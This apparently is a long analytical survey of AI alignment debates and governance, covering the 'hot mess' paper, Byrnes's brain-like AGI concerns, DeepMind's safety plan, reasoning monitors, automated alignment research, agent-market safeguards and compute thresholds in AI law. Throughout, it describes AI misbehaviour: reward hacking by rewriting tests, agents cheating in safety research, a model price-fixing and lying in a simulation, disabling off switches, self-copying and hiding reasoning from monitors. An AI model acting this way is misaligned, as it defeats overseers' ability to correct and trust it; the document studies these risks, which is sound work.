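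A forum post by RobertM, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a share of the error reveals little about how dangerous a model is. These invented figures illustrate the problem:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 67% |

The larger model is more "incoherent" by this measure, yet it is more accurate and its answers vary less. RobertM also points out that for Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. In a reply, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different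 causes and remedies.

The finding about long reasoning is better supported than the forecast, but it comes from language models that learned from both text and reward, on tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues think their tasks did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve, which is the situation Cotra describes. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also make no errors for this method to analyse. The experiments can't show how steady a learner with a different design would be.

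### Brain-like learners

Byrnes accepts that today's language models are mostly not scheming. He worries about the brain-like AI he expects to replace them, which would be built on the simple core of intelligence he thinks they lack. It would become competent through reinforcement learning, without imitating human text. He thinks such a system would be ruthless by default and would treat people as one more mechanism to exploit.

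His explanation starts with how a language model learns. If the next word in a text is "sorry", pretraining makes the model more likely to produce "sorry" in the same situation, so what it observes turns directly into what it does. By contrast, a person who sees someone queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if they already want some.

Most people have innate social drives, so they feel sorry for someone who looks sad, or care whether others approve of what they do. Without such drives, everything they learned about other people would only help them get what they already wanted. A brain-like AI could read every book on ethics and become very good at predicting what people consider kind, without coming to want to be kind.

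The AI's aims would come from a reward function, the code that determines how much reward each outcome earns. Programmers would have to write this function, and Byrnes expects two kinds of failure. One is that the function rewards something the programmers didn't want. For instance, if it rewards passing software tests, the system can replace the tests with ones that always pass. Rewarding good conduct has a similar flaw, because a reward based on observed behaviour can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught".

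The other failure can occur even if the code is right. A system that plans ahead has to estimate how rewarding a plan will be before trying it. If it wrongly expects a high reward, the actual result will correct the estimate for next time, but that is too late if the system has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function. A brain-like AI would also keep learning while in use, so good intentions at one moment would not guarantee good intentions after months of new ideas.

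Developers of chat models avoid some of these problems by training a second network to predict human approval and using its predictions as the reward. Byrnes thinks this works only because the reward makes small adjustments to the model's existing behaviour. If developers optimise too hard for the reward, the model produces nonsense that scores well, such as the word "bean" repeated. This is harmless in a chat model, but a brain-like system would need strong reward to learn anything at all, and Byrnes expects it to exploit the same kind of flaw with competent long-term plans.

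The argument is coherent, but nobody has built such a machine, so no experiment can yet confirm it. Its weakest point is the assumption that the system would not imitate at all. If developers combine the new method with language models, as Greenblatt expects, the result might keep some imitated character. Humans also complicate the argument, because most are not ruthless even though, on Byrnes's account, their brains learn from reward. Byrnes accepts this, and guesses that the brain's recipe for compassion is equivalent to dozens to hundreds of lines of code. A solution therefore probably exists, but nobody knows what that code is, and a company could build the learner before anyone finds it.

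### Successors and groups

Under recursive self-improvement, a successor's aims still come from the text, reward or new method that the previous AI used to build it. But a long chain of successors creates more chances for mistakes. If each generation has a 95% chance of keeping the intended aims and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that they survive ten generations is about 60%. That chance would be much higher if the AI systems were good at alignment research, and much lower if one of them deliberately passed on its own aims.

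In a group of agents, harmful results can come from how the group rewards its members. Suppose agents that exaggerate make 10% of sales in a market. Buyers slightly prefer their offers, so each month the ratio of exaggerators' sales to honest agents' sales rises by a fifth. Exaggerators will make half of all sales after a year and about 90% after two. This can happen without any owner asking for dishonesty, as long as owners keep giving more work to the agents that sell the most.

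A single model can contain a similar process. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded in training for keeping users engaged. The network might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, although none of its characters cared about it.

The classic argument fits such cases badly. A market has no plan to avoid shutdown, and instrumental convergence doesn't give it one, though each owner may have a reason to keep their own agent running. Ordinary bad behaviour by one agent is also easy to mistake for a group effect. In one simulation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a business, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. That harm came from the agent's own choices in pursuit of a goal people had given it. Developers of patchwork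 AGI would have to deal with both group effects and bad behaviour by individual agents, and making the agents better behaved would solve only the second problem.

### Yudkowsky and Soares against Belrose and Pope

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that these differences between routes matter little. Developers grow an AI by training it instead of writing it line by line, and many different aims would produce the same good scores in training. They expect the resulting aims to be strange, and argue that a superintelligence free to pursue them would use the world's resources for something other than human life. The book applies this argument to superintelligence built with anything resembling current methods, whichever company builds it.

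Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but people did not end up wanting as many children as possible. They evolved a taste for sweet food, which once helped them survive, and then invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, once an AI system has new options, pursuing the aims it learned in training may no longer produce what the training rewarded.

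Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strong evidence that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee that a system has the intended aims. It doesn't establish how far the system's aims will differ from the intended ones. Human aims differ from what evolution selected for, yet many people care about strangers and animals. To conclude that unintended aims would lead to human extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that those aims would leave almost no room for people. How likely that is may well depend on whether the system learned from human writing.

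Byrnes shares their fear of extinction but rejects part of the analogy. Evolution shaped innate drives, and those drives then shaped what each person learned to want. AI developers can write the drives themselves, so he expects only the second step to remain, though it still has to go right. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about final results, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend. He had attributed the opposite view to Yudkowsky, but a commenter on *Foom and Doom 2* replied that Yudkowsky never claimed this, and Byrnes added a note that he may have misread him.

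Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the case for optimism in *AI is easy to control* (2023), arguing that developers have far more control over an AI than parents or governments have over people. Developers can read and change every number in the network, run it in any situation they like and start again if they dislike the result. Training also adjusts the network directly towards the desired behaviour, which nobody can do to a child's brain. Byrnes reports in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, that Belrose and Pope estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

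Belrose and Pope add that basic human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years, and that an AI trained on human text will pick them up early. They see jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, as a way for the user rather than the developer to control the model, and so don't accept them as evidence that AI is hard to control. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that models have wills of their own, but it does little to reassure a developer who wants to prevent misuse.

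Pope has also argued against the evolutionary analogy. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he won a $50,000 first prize in 2023 for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new fields while its good behaviour does not. Like Hanson, Pope attributes humanity's sudden advance to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned. AI training already retains what a model learns, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump. This argument is stronger for language models than for Byrnes's brain-like AI, which would move from fixed training to learning that accumulates while it runs.

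*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that access to a network's numbers is very different from understanding them. Researchers can probably work out what happens inside these systems eventually, but they are slow, and what they learn may help developers build more capable systems before it helps anyone make them safe. Belrose and Pope could answer that training works without such understanding, as it does in animals and children. But an animal trainer can usually see when the training has failed, whereas a system that is good at deception might hide the failure.

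The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues partly support Belrose and Pope. A small amount of well-chosen advice greatly improved a model's behaviour in situations it had not trained on. But ten times as much text that showed the right behaviour without giving good reasons for it made little difference, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of their methods work. The model was easy to control once they had found the right examples, but they needed a test that revealed the problem before they could look for those examples.

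All of that evidence comes from models that learned to behave by imitating people. The 1% estimate is about AI in general, so it also covers systems that learn mainly from reward, for which Belrose and Pope have much less evidence. If superintelligence grows out of language models, Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain why so little of the concern for people in human writing would survive the rest of the training.

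## Technical safety work and the route each kind presupposes

Training that makes a language model behave well may do nothing for a system that learns in some other way. Technical safety research therefore depends on a forecast of how developers will build AGI, but researchers seldom state theirs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) does state its forecast, as part of Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from misuse and misalignment. Its first author, Rohin Shah, also separated development models from risk models.

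### DeepMind's five assumptions

| Assumption | What the plan does because of it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Relies on methods that fit today's training process | If progress stalls, much of the work loses its point, but so does the danger. If a new paradigm takes over, much of the plan no longer applies |
| AI has no ceiling at human level | Uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone | People could oversee AI directly |
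| Timing is uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Favours protections that developers could adopt at any moment | Slower, more fundamental research would deserve more of the effort |
| Progress may accelerate as AI automates research | Hands more and more safety work to AI | People would have longer to do the work themselves |
| Capability grows roughly continuously as inputs grow | Tests each model and prepares only for the next few steps | A serious flaw may first appear in a system too capable to correct |

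If AI stopped at human level, arrived late or did little to speed up research, DeepMind would only have planned for harder conditions than it faced. A new paradigm or a sudden jump in capability would undermine the plan far more.

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as systems that gain their abilities through learning and search, using growing amounts of compute and data and increasingly efficient algorithms. They include tools and scaffolds in this definition. Their examples of alternatives are digital copies of human minds and systems that hardly learn. They argue that no alternative is progressing nearly as fast, and that existing data centres and expertise give the current approach a large head start.

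This definition has a weakness, because the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects might count as part of the current paradigm. It would also rely on learning, but it would not begin by imitating human text. If such AI were built, many methods for language models would fail even though the first assumption was technically true. Shah and colleagues do consider radically different training methods within the paradigm. They think such a method is unlikely to cause a large jump, but they don't rule it out.

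The continuity assumption is about inputs, such as compute and research effort, not dates. Suppose a flaw first becomes visible at one level of training compute and becomes catastrophic at a hundred times that level. If each new model uses four times the compute of the last, three or four models will show the flaw before one is dangerous. This holds whether the models appear over four years or four months. If a single new design brings the same gain as that hundredfold increase in compute, developers may get no warning.

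Shah and colleagues cite a study that forecast average scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. They found very few tasks on which models had gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and in those cases compute had grown roughly tenfold or more. This is decent evidence that language models improve continuously, though an error of 20 points could hide a dangerous new skill. It is much weaker evidence about a new design, which would have no earlier versions on the same curve.

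### Testing and correcting successive models

The central method in DeepMind's plan is to train a model, look for bad behaviour, correct it and repeat with the next model. Anthropic's work on blackmail by Claude followed this pattern.

People have to recognise a model's bad answers to correct it, which gets harder as models become more capable than they are. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps the human judge. Two copies of a model might each look for flaws in the other's answers, so that a copy is penalised for even a subtle mistake. Developers then search for situations in which the model still fails and add them to its training. Finally, a separate team tries to disprove the assumptions behind the safety claims.

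This method suits the scale-and-data route, because each model resembles the next. It is much less useful if the first impressive version of a new design is already dangerous. It also works poorly for a system that keeps learning after the tests. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that such a system might work out later what it failed to understand during a test, so the result would soon be out of date.

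Shah and colleagues left that problem for later because the models of 2025 learned little while in use, so their goals were unlikely to change much. But developers are trying to build models that keep learning after training. This strategy could therefore become less effective even if general intelligence comes from language models with a few additions.

### Inspecting the network and reading its reasoning

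Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is well-meaning or behaves well only during tests. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying what the model's network is calculating. This is difficult because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match a single recognisable concept, such as a place or a type of programming error.

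In 2025 Shah and colleagues considered this research not yet mature enough to reveal whether a model was hiding its aims. It has since had some practical uses. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, AI agents adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less likely to flatter users, then trained the model on the better answers it gave. Such uses fall far short of certifying that a model is safe. Finding a bad aim also doesn't remove it, and if developers train a model until their detector stops reporting problems, the model may just learn to avoid the detector.

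Interpretability requires only a trained network and someone with access to its internals. Researchers could also inspect what a brain-like AI had learned, though they would have to adapt their tools. The main danger is that a sudden takeoff could be over before anyone understood the new design. In a network of agents with different owners, nobody has access to all the models, and a harmful pattern may lie in the exchanges between them.

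Reading a model's written reasoning is much easier. Today's language models do a limited amount of calculation before each token, so a long argument generally has to pass through the text they write. A person or another model can check that text for signs of cheating or deception. In the same study, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 records of AI agents doing safety research, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its reasoning, but warns that future models may be different.

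Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as language models continue to reason in words. A more efficient design could end that at once, as happens in the scenario *AI 2027*. A brain-like learner might never write down its thoughts. Even without a new design, a model could learn to keep suspicious thoughts out of its text if developers penalize them in training. Monitoring is useful now, but it would be the easiest to lose of the methods discussed here.

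### AI that does alignment research

If AI speeds up capabilities work while people do all the safety work, safety will fall behind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes the problem as a race between two feedback loops. One is recursive self-improvement. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them align its successors, measure risks and hold back dangerous development, which gives them safe access to still better AI.

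Carlsmith's strategy depends on a "sweet spot", a period when AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the defences against it. Developers would try to stay there as long as possible and use the AI to prepare for the next stage. Carlsmith accepts that the sweet spot may not exist, or may be too short. A range of capability that takes a year to cross at today's pace would take about five weeks if progress were ten times faster, though AI would also do more safety work in each of those weeks.

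He lists three further objections. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, a misaligned AI may sabotage the research, and an AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. Even so, he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it.

Byrnes thinks that by the time the brain-like AI he expects could contribute meaningfully to alignment research, building superintelligence would be easier than that research. It would take only a little more trial and error with a method that already worked, whereas alignment would still require difficult new ideas. He also thinks an AI would need to be aligned already to help with alignment, because an unaligned one would have no reason to care whether its research was right. At best it would try to impress people, who have often been impressed by bad ideas about alignment.

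However, one kind of AI could help with safety work on another. Even if brain-like AI suddenly goes from useless to dangerous, language models could do the safety work beforehand. Byrnes welcomes such help but doubted that language models would ever work as independent researchers. Experiments in 2026 tested whether they could.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from them. The agents had to find a training method that makes the larger model do as well as if the labels had been correct. Their score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

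PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

S is the larger model's accuracy with the new method, W is the small model's accuracy, and C is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W were 60% and C were 80%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean that S was 70%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000, but they worked far more hours, about 800 in total. One of their best ideas gave no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on a full-sized Claude model. The agents also looked for ways around the problem. On mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which let them ignore the small model.

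In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents work on a wider set of problems. These were ten faults of small language models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, though the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their scores.

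Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Carlsmith's second loop has to repeat this step, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. But the study measured only ten known faults and did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

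These results count against Byrnes's prediction about language models, at least for problems whose solutions can be scored. They do less to address his worry about a sudden takeoff, because no brain-like AI exists yet for the agents to test their methods on. Until then, the most useful work would be theoretical, and its quality is much harder to measure.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, is mainly about the lack of a reliable score. It argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. AI agents learn from human approval, which teaches them to avoid the errors people notice but not the ones people miss. Agents may also make errors that a person would not, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and revealing to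 the model that it is being tested.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. The model then passes five tests, each of which an honest model would always pass and a scheming model would pass a quarter of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they share a flaw, so that a model that passes one will pass them all, the chance is still 20%. Agents with the same training may well design tests that share a flaw, and thousands of pages of results would make the flaw harder to spot.

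In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but alignment researchers may discover them only after a company has released a dangerous system. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using benchmarks to test whether a fix works. But people still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure what matters, a task that Bowkis and colleagues think neither people nor AI can yet do reliably. The 2026 evidence therefore supports handing AI the well-defined parts of alignment research, but doesn't establish whether AI can do the rest.

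### Theory before the system exists

If a dangerous system could appear without useful predecessors, people would have to solve alignment in advance. This idea motivated agent foundations, a research programme associated with MIRI. Its researchers looked for mathematical descriptions of goals, decisions and agents that would hold however the machine was built. They asked, for example, how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and whether it would keep its goals when it designs a successor.

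One problem was how to design an agent that accepts being switched off. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 100 units of value if it keeps running and none if someone presses its off switch. It then has a reason to disable the switch. Designers could credit it with 100 units whenever someone presses the switch, which makes the two outcomes equally valuable to it. But then it has no reason to repair a broken switch or to build successors that have one. Small examples like this can expose a flaw in a proposed solution before anyone builds the system.

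Agent foundations doesn't depend on a particular architecture, so its results could still apply under a new paradigm, but only if the real system resembles the mathematical agent. A language model has no explicit measure of value that a designer could adjust, and its behaviour is often too inconsistent to match any simple measure. The work is also slow. Shah and colleagues regard it as a worthwhile long-term investment but leave it out of a plan that has to be ready at any time. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders believed by early 2024 that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment.

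AI's recent success in proving theorems could speed up the programme. But a correct theorem about agents helps only if its definitions fit the system that somebody eventually builds, and no proof checker can confirm that they do.

Byrnes makes the narrower bet that the next paradigm will resemble the human brain, so he studies brains to learn where human motives come from and how to give an AI better ones. Brains already exist, so he has something to examine, which agent foundations lacks. He thinks this work has to happen while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant. It would be mostly wasted if language models reached general intelligence first, or if the missing insight had nothing to do with brains. Publishing it is also risky, because a better understanding of the brain could help people build brain-like AI. Research on motives seems safer to publish than research on how the cortex learns.

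### Four layers of safeguards for agent networks

All the work described so far tries to make an individual AI system safe. Shah and colleagues set aside "structural risks", harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment. They also concede that their defence against misuse could fail if dangerous abilities came from combining simple components, because a criminal could rebuild one component without its safeguards.

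These are the problems that matter most if general intelligence first appears as a patchwork of agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a market in which such agents trade:

1. Market design sets the rules of exchange. Agents work in an enclosed environment with controlled links to the outside world, and they pay for costs they impose on others. Automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal.
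2. Baseline agent safety sets conditions for entry. Each agent has to be aligned, resist manipulation by other agents and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. Overseers must also be able to stop any work that it has passed on to others.
3. Monitoring looks for trouble in the network as a whole, such as collusion or a cluster of agents that is rapidly gaining ability. Some of the warning thresholds stay secret, because agents might otherwise keep their activity just below them.
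4. Regulation provides authority from outside the market, through legal liability, insurance, common standards and limits on how much power one group of agents can gather.

In the earlier market, where exaggerating agents slowly displace honest ones, retraining one exaggerator does little because buyers will move to the next. Market rules can change which behavior is profitable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, for example, that agents deposit a bond before they take on important tasks. If an agent gains $100 by cheating and overseers catch one cheat in five, a bond of more than $500 makes cheating unprofitable on average, even if the agent keeps the $100. Bonds work less well when cheating is hard to detect, and no bond could cover the cost of a catastrophe.

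Some direct evidence suggests that safety work on single models isn't enough. Anthropic found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. The agents worked in teams with a common goal, not in open markets, so the study supports that claim more than it supports the proposed remedy.

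The proposal has several weaknesses, most of which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but any link that lets them do so can also let harm out. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless buyers pay extra for certified safety. Whoever runs the central registry and the circuit breakers would have great power and could misuse it. Most importantly, the rules protect only a market that agents can't easily leave, and many owners will go outside it if they can get the same work done faster there.

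### How each strategy fares on each route

In the table, "works" means that a strategy can still serve its purpose if general intelligence comes from the route in that column, not that the strategy would be enough by itself. The architectural insight column assumes a sudden change like the one Byrnes describes, and the agent scaffolding column assumes an open network with many owners.

| Strategy | Scale and data | Architectural insight | Recursive self-improvement | Agent scaffolding |
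|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and correcting successive models | Works: each model resembles the next | Fails: the first version worth testing may already be dangerous | Weakened: people have less time to study each model | Weakened: owners can correct their own agents, but nobody can retrain the network |
| Interpretability | Works: tools carry over between similar networks | Weakened: researchers have to adapt their tools, perhaps in a hurry | Weakened: designs may change faster than people can study them | Weakened: it explains single agents but not their exchanges |
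| Readable reasoning | Works: language models still do their long reasoning in text | Fails: the new system may not think in words | Weakened: AI researchers may find faster designs that don't use text | Weakened: messages are readable, but no one sees them all |
| AI-assisted alignment research | Works: useful models come before the most dangerous ones | Weakened: language models can help in advance, but have no system to test | Weakened: safety work speeds up too, but undetected errors can pass to successors | Weakened: AI can simulate markets, but real records belong to many companies |
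| Agent foundations | Weakened: trained models have no explicit goal to analyse | Weakened: results may fit a new design, but only if they are ready in time | Weakened: it studies whether successors keep their goals, but has no finished answer | Fails: a theory of one agent's goals does not govern a market |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Fails: language models get their aims from text and training, not innate drives | Works: provided that the new design is brain-like | Weakened: it helps only if the loop leads to a brain-like design | Fails: it concerns the motives of a single learner |
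| Four layers for agent networks | Weakened: market rules limit what a model can do to others, but do not align it | Fails: one system could overpower the whole market | Weakened: limits can slow a loop inside the market, but not one inside a laboratory | Works: the rules cover exchanges as well as individual agents |

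## Laws and company rules and the route each presupposes

Safety methods help only if developers use them, and governments can require them to by law. Legislators then have to decide which systems the law covers. They usually choose a feature that officials can measure early, such as the size of a training run or the ability to do AI research. Each feature identifies dangerous systems much better on one route to general intelligence than on the others.

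### Training compute as the trigger

Training compute is the most common criterion for deciding which models face stricter rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must then meet duties that include adversarial testing and incident reporting, according to the compliance guide Agent Liability EU. They must also address risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

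California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26, as does a federal bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, though officials could later redefine the figure in the federal bill. According to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, that bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine violators at least $1 million a day.

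If general intelligence comes from scale, these rules make sense. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, and before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, even though there is no model to test yet. Large runs are also hard to hide. Suppose a data-centre chip can do 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40% of that. In 100 days one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 29,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. Few organisations can pay that, and the rest are exempt from the paperwork.

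The EU's lower threshold is outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission can change the number without a new law. A review was among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

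Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 will take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A regulator worried about one fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, should then lower the threshold every year. But if the worry is abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise to follow the largest models, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

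### What a compute threshold would miss in Byrnes's scenario

Training compute is a much worse guide if general intelligence still requires a new idea. The table compares the legal thresholds with Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI and a higher estimate from a commenter on his essay.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Data-centre chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's threshold | 10^26 | 29,000 for 100 days |
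| EU threshold | 10^25 | 2,900 for 100 days |
| Human lifetime of brain activity (commenter's estimate) | 3 × 10^23 | 87 for 100 days |
| Brain-like AI (Byrnes's estimate) | 2 × 10^22 | 6 for 100 days |
| One gaming card running for two weeks | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 for three and a half days |

The last row assumes a card that does 10^14 operations per second without pause. Its total is about 830,000 times smaller than California's threshold. Byrnes's two claims about hardware are not quite consistent at that speed, because one such card would need more than six years to do 2 × 10^22 operations. To finish in two weeks, a team would need about 165 cards. At $2,000 each, they would cost $330,000, which a small company or a university department could still afford.

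This is why Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train such a system once the method is known. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says it would help only marginally if governments knew where all the giant data centres are and what code they run. He worries about researchers trying out small models and publishing the results online. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that discussing such regulation is a waste of time.

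Lowering the threshold enough to solve the problem would make the rule much broader. A threshold of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would be 500 times lower than the EU's, and Chinchilla, a 2022 model, used almost thirty times that much compute. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading data-centre chip of 2023. Byrnes's system would fall in the monitored range, but 16 H100s could train it in a little over five weeks, and a cluster of that size would not need to be registered. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more powerful methods, which is the kind of rule Byrnes considers hopeless.

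Thresholds look more useful if Greenblatt is right that the first versions of a new method will be inefficient. If the first version needs a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes expects, training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. Regulators would then have some warning, though only until someone made the method more efficient.

Efforts to stop data centre construction rest on the same assumption about scale. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would halt new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. A long moratorium would slow the growth of language models considerably. It would do little about a method that runs on six chips, and it would give researchers a reason to look for such a method. Existing data centres could also still run large groups of agents.

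### Compute spent after training

Training thresholds have a second weakness, which matters even if general intelligence comes from language models. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered the effects of developers spending more compute on inference, which means running a model after training. A model's abilities then depend partly on how much its user is willing to pay, so the compute used to train it is no longer a reliable measure of the danger.

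In the 2023 study of post-training improvements, using a trained checker to choose the best of 100 answers had the same effect on a mathematics test as 26 times more training compute. With the checker, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, would therefore match the test score of a model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. Scaffolding has a similar effect, and people with no connection to the developer may add it after release.

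Regulators could try to count run-time compute as well, but the amounts may be too small to stand out. Running a network takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents used 500 billion parameters per token (an assumed figure), writing their 130 billion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is around 1% of the EU threshold, even though the result was one of the most impressive of the year. Ordinary use by millions of people takes far more compute in total.

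Ord also saw an advantage in this shift: if the most capable use of a model is very expensive, few people can afford it at first, so a thief who copies the model's parameters gains less. This protection weakens as prices fall. Companies can also use expensive reasoning internally to train the next model. A model that thinks for a long time produces better answers than it normally would, and the next model can learn to produce those answers quickly. Repeating the process might become a form of self-improvement. Any training threshold would apply to the next model only after the company had been using the stronger system internally.

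An open network of agents could avoid these thresholds. If each agent's model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, none would reach them, however capable the network became.

Capability tests address some of these objections because they measure what a system can do, however its developers built it. But the result depends on the tester's tools and budget. A regulator could ask for scores at several levels of spending, such as $10, $1,000 and $100,000 per task, and check whether they were still rising at the highest level. This would have made a run like OpenAI's less surprising, though no regulator can spend millions of dollars on every dangerous task. Another option is to regulate companies instead of models, as California partly does with its revenue test. That would impose duties on a large company whatever method it used, but not on Byrnes's small team.

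### Monitoring and slowing automated research

If AI that improves AI is the main danger, regulators need to know what a few laboratories are doing before any product is released. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting rules, including those in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies should measure. They propose three priorities, starting with visibility.

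Companies would send standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Some indicators, such as how spending is split between researchers, experiments and running automated researchers, would help estimate whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Others, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI, would help detect the start of one. Governments could go further and place inspectors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks. Legal duties would matter because voluntary openness has limits, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

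Alan Chan, the governance researcher who co-led that work, had already co-written *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, which permissions it has and how often it tries to subvert its instructions. The paper recommends combining these figures, since each one can mislead. For example, it would be worrying if AI took over more important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. Governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and publish only industry totals.

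These indicators suit the laboratory loop well. On the scale route, they would show that research was speeding up, but not what the next model could do. They would probably miss a small team with a new kind of learner, because in Byrnes's scenario takeoff needs no automated research and there is no earlier internal use to report. They would also miss a network of agents unless its members were doing AI research for a company that had to report it.

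The second priority is to steer and constrain the loop. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require safety measures before a company expands automated research, limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They also want some automated research to run on isolated networks, so that a system can't copy itself elsewhere. They warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

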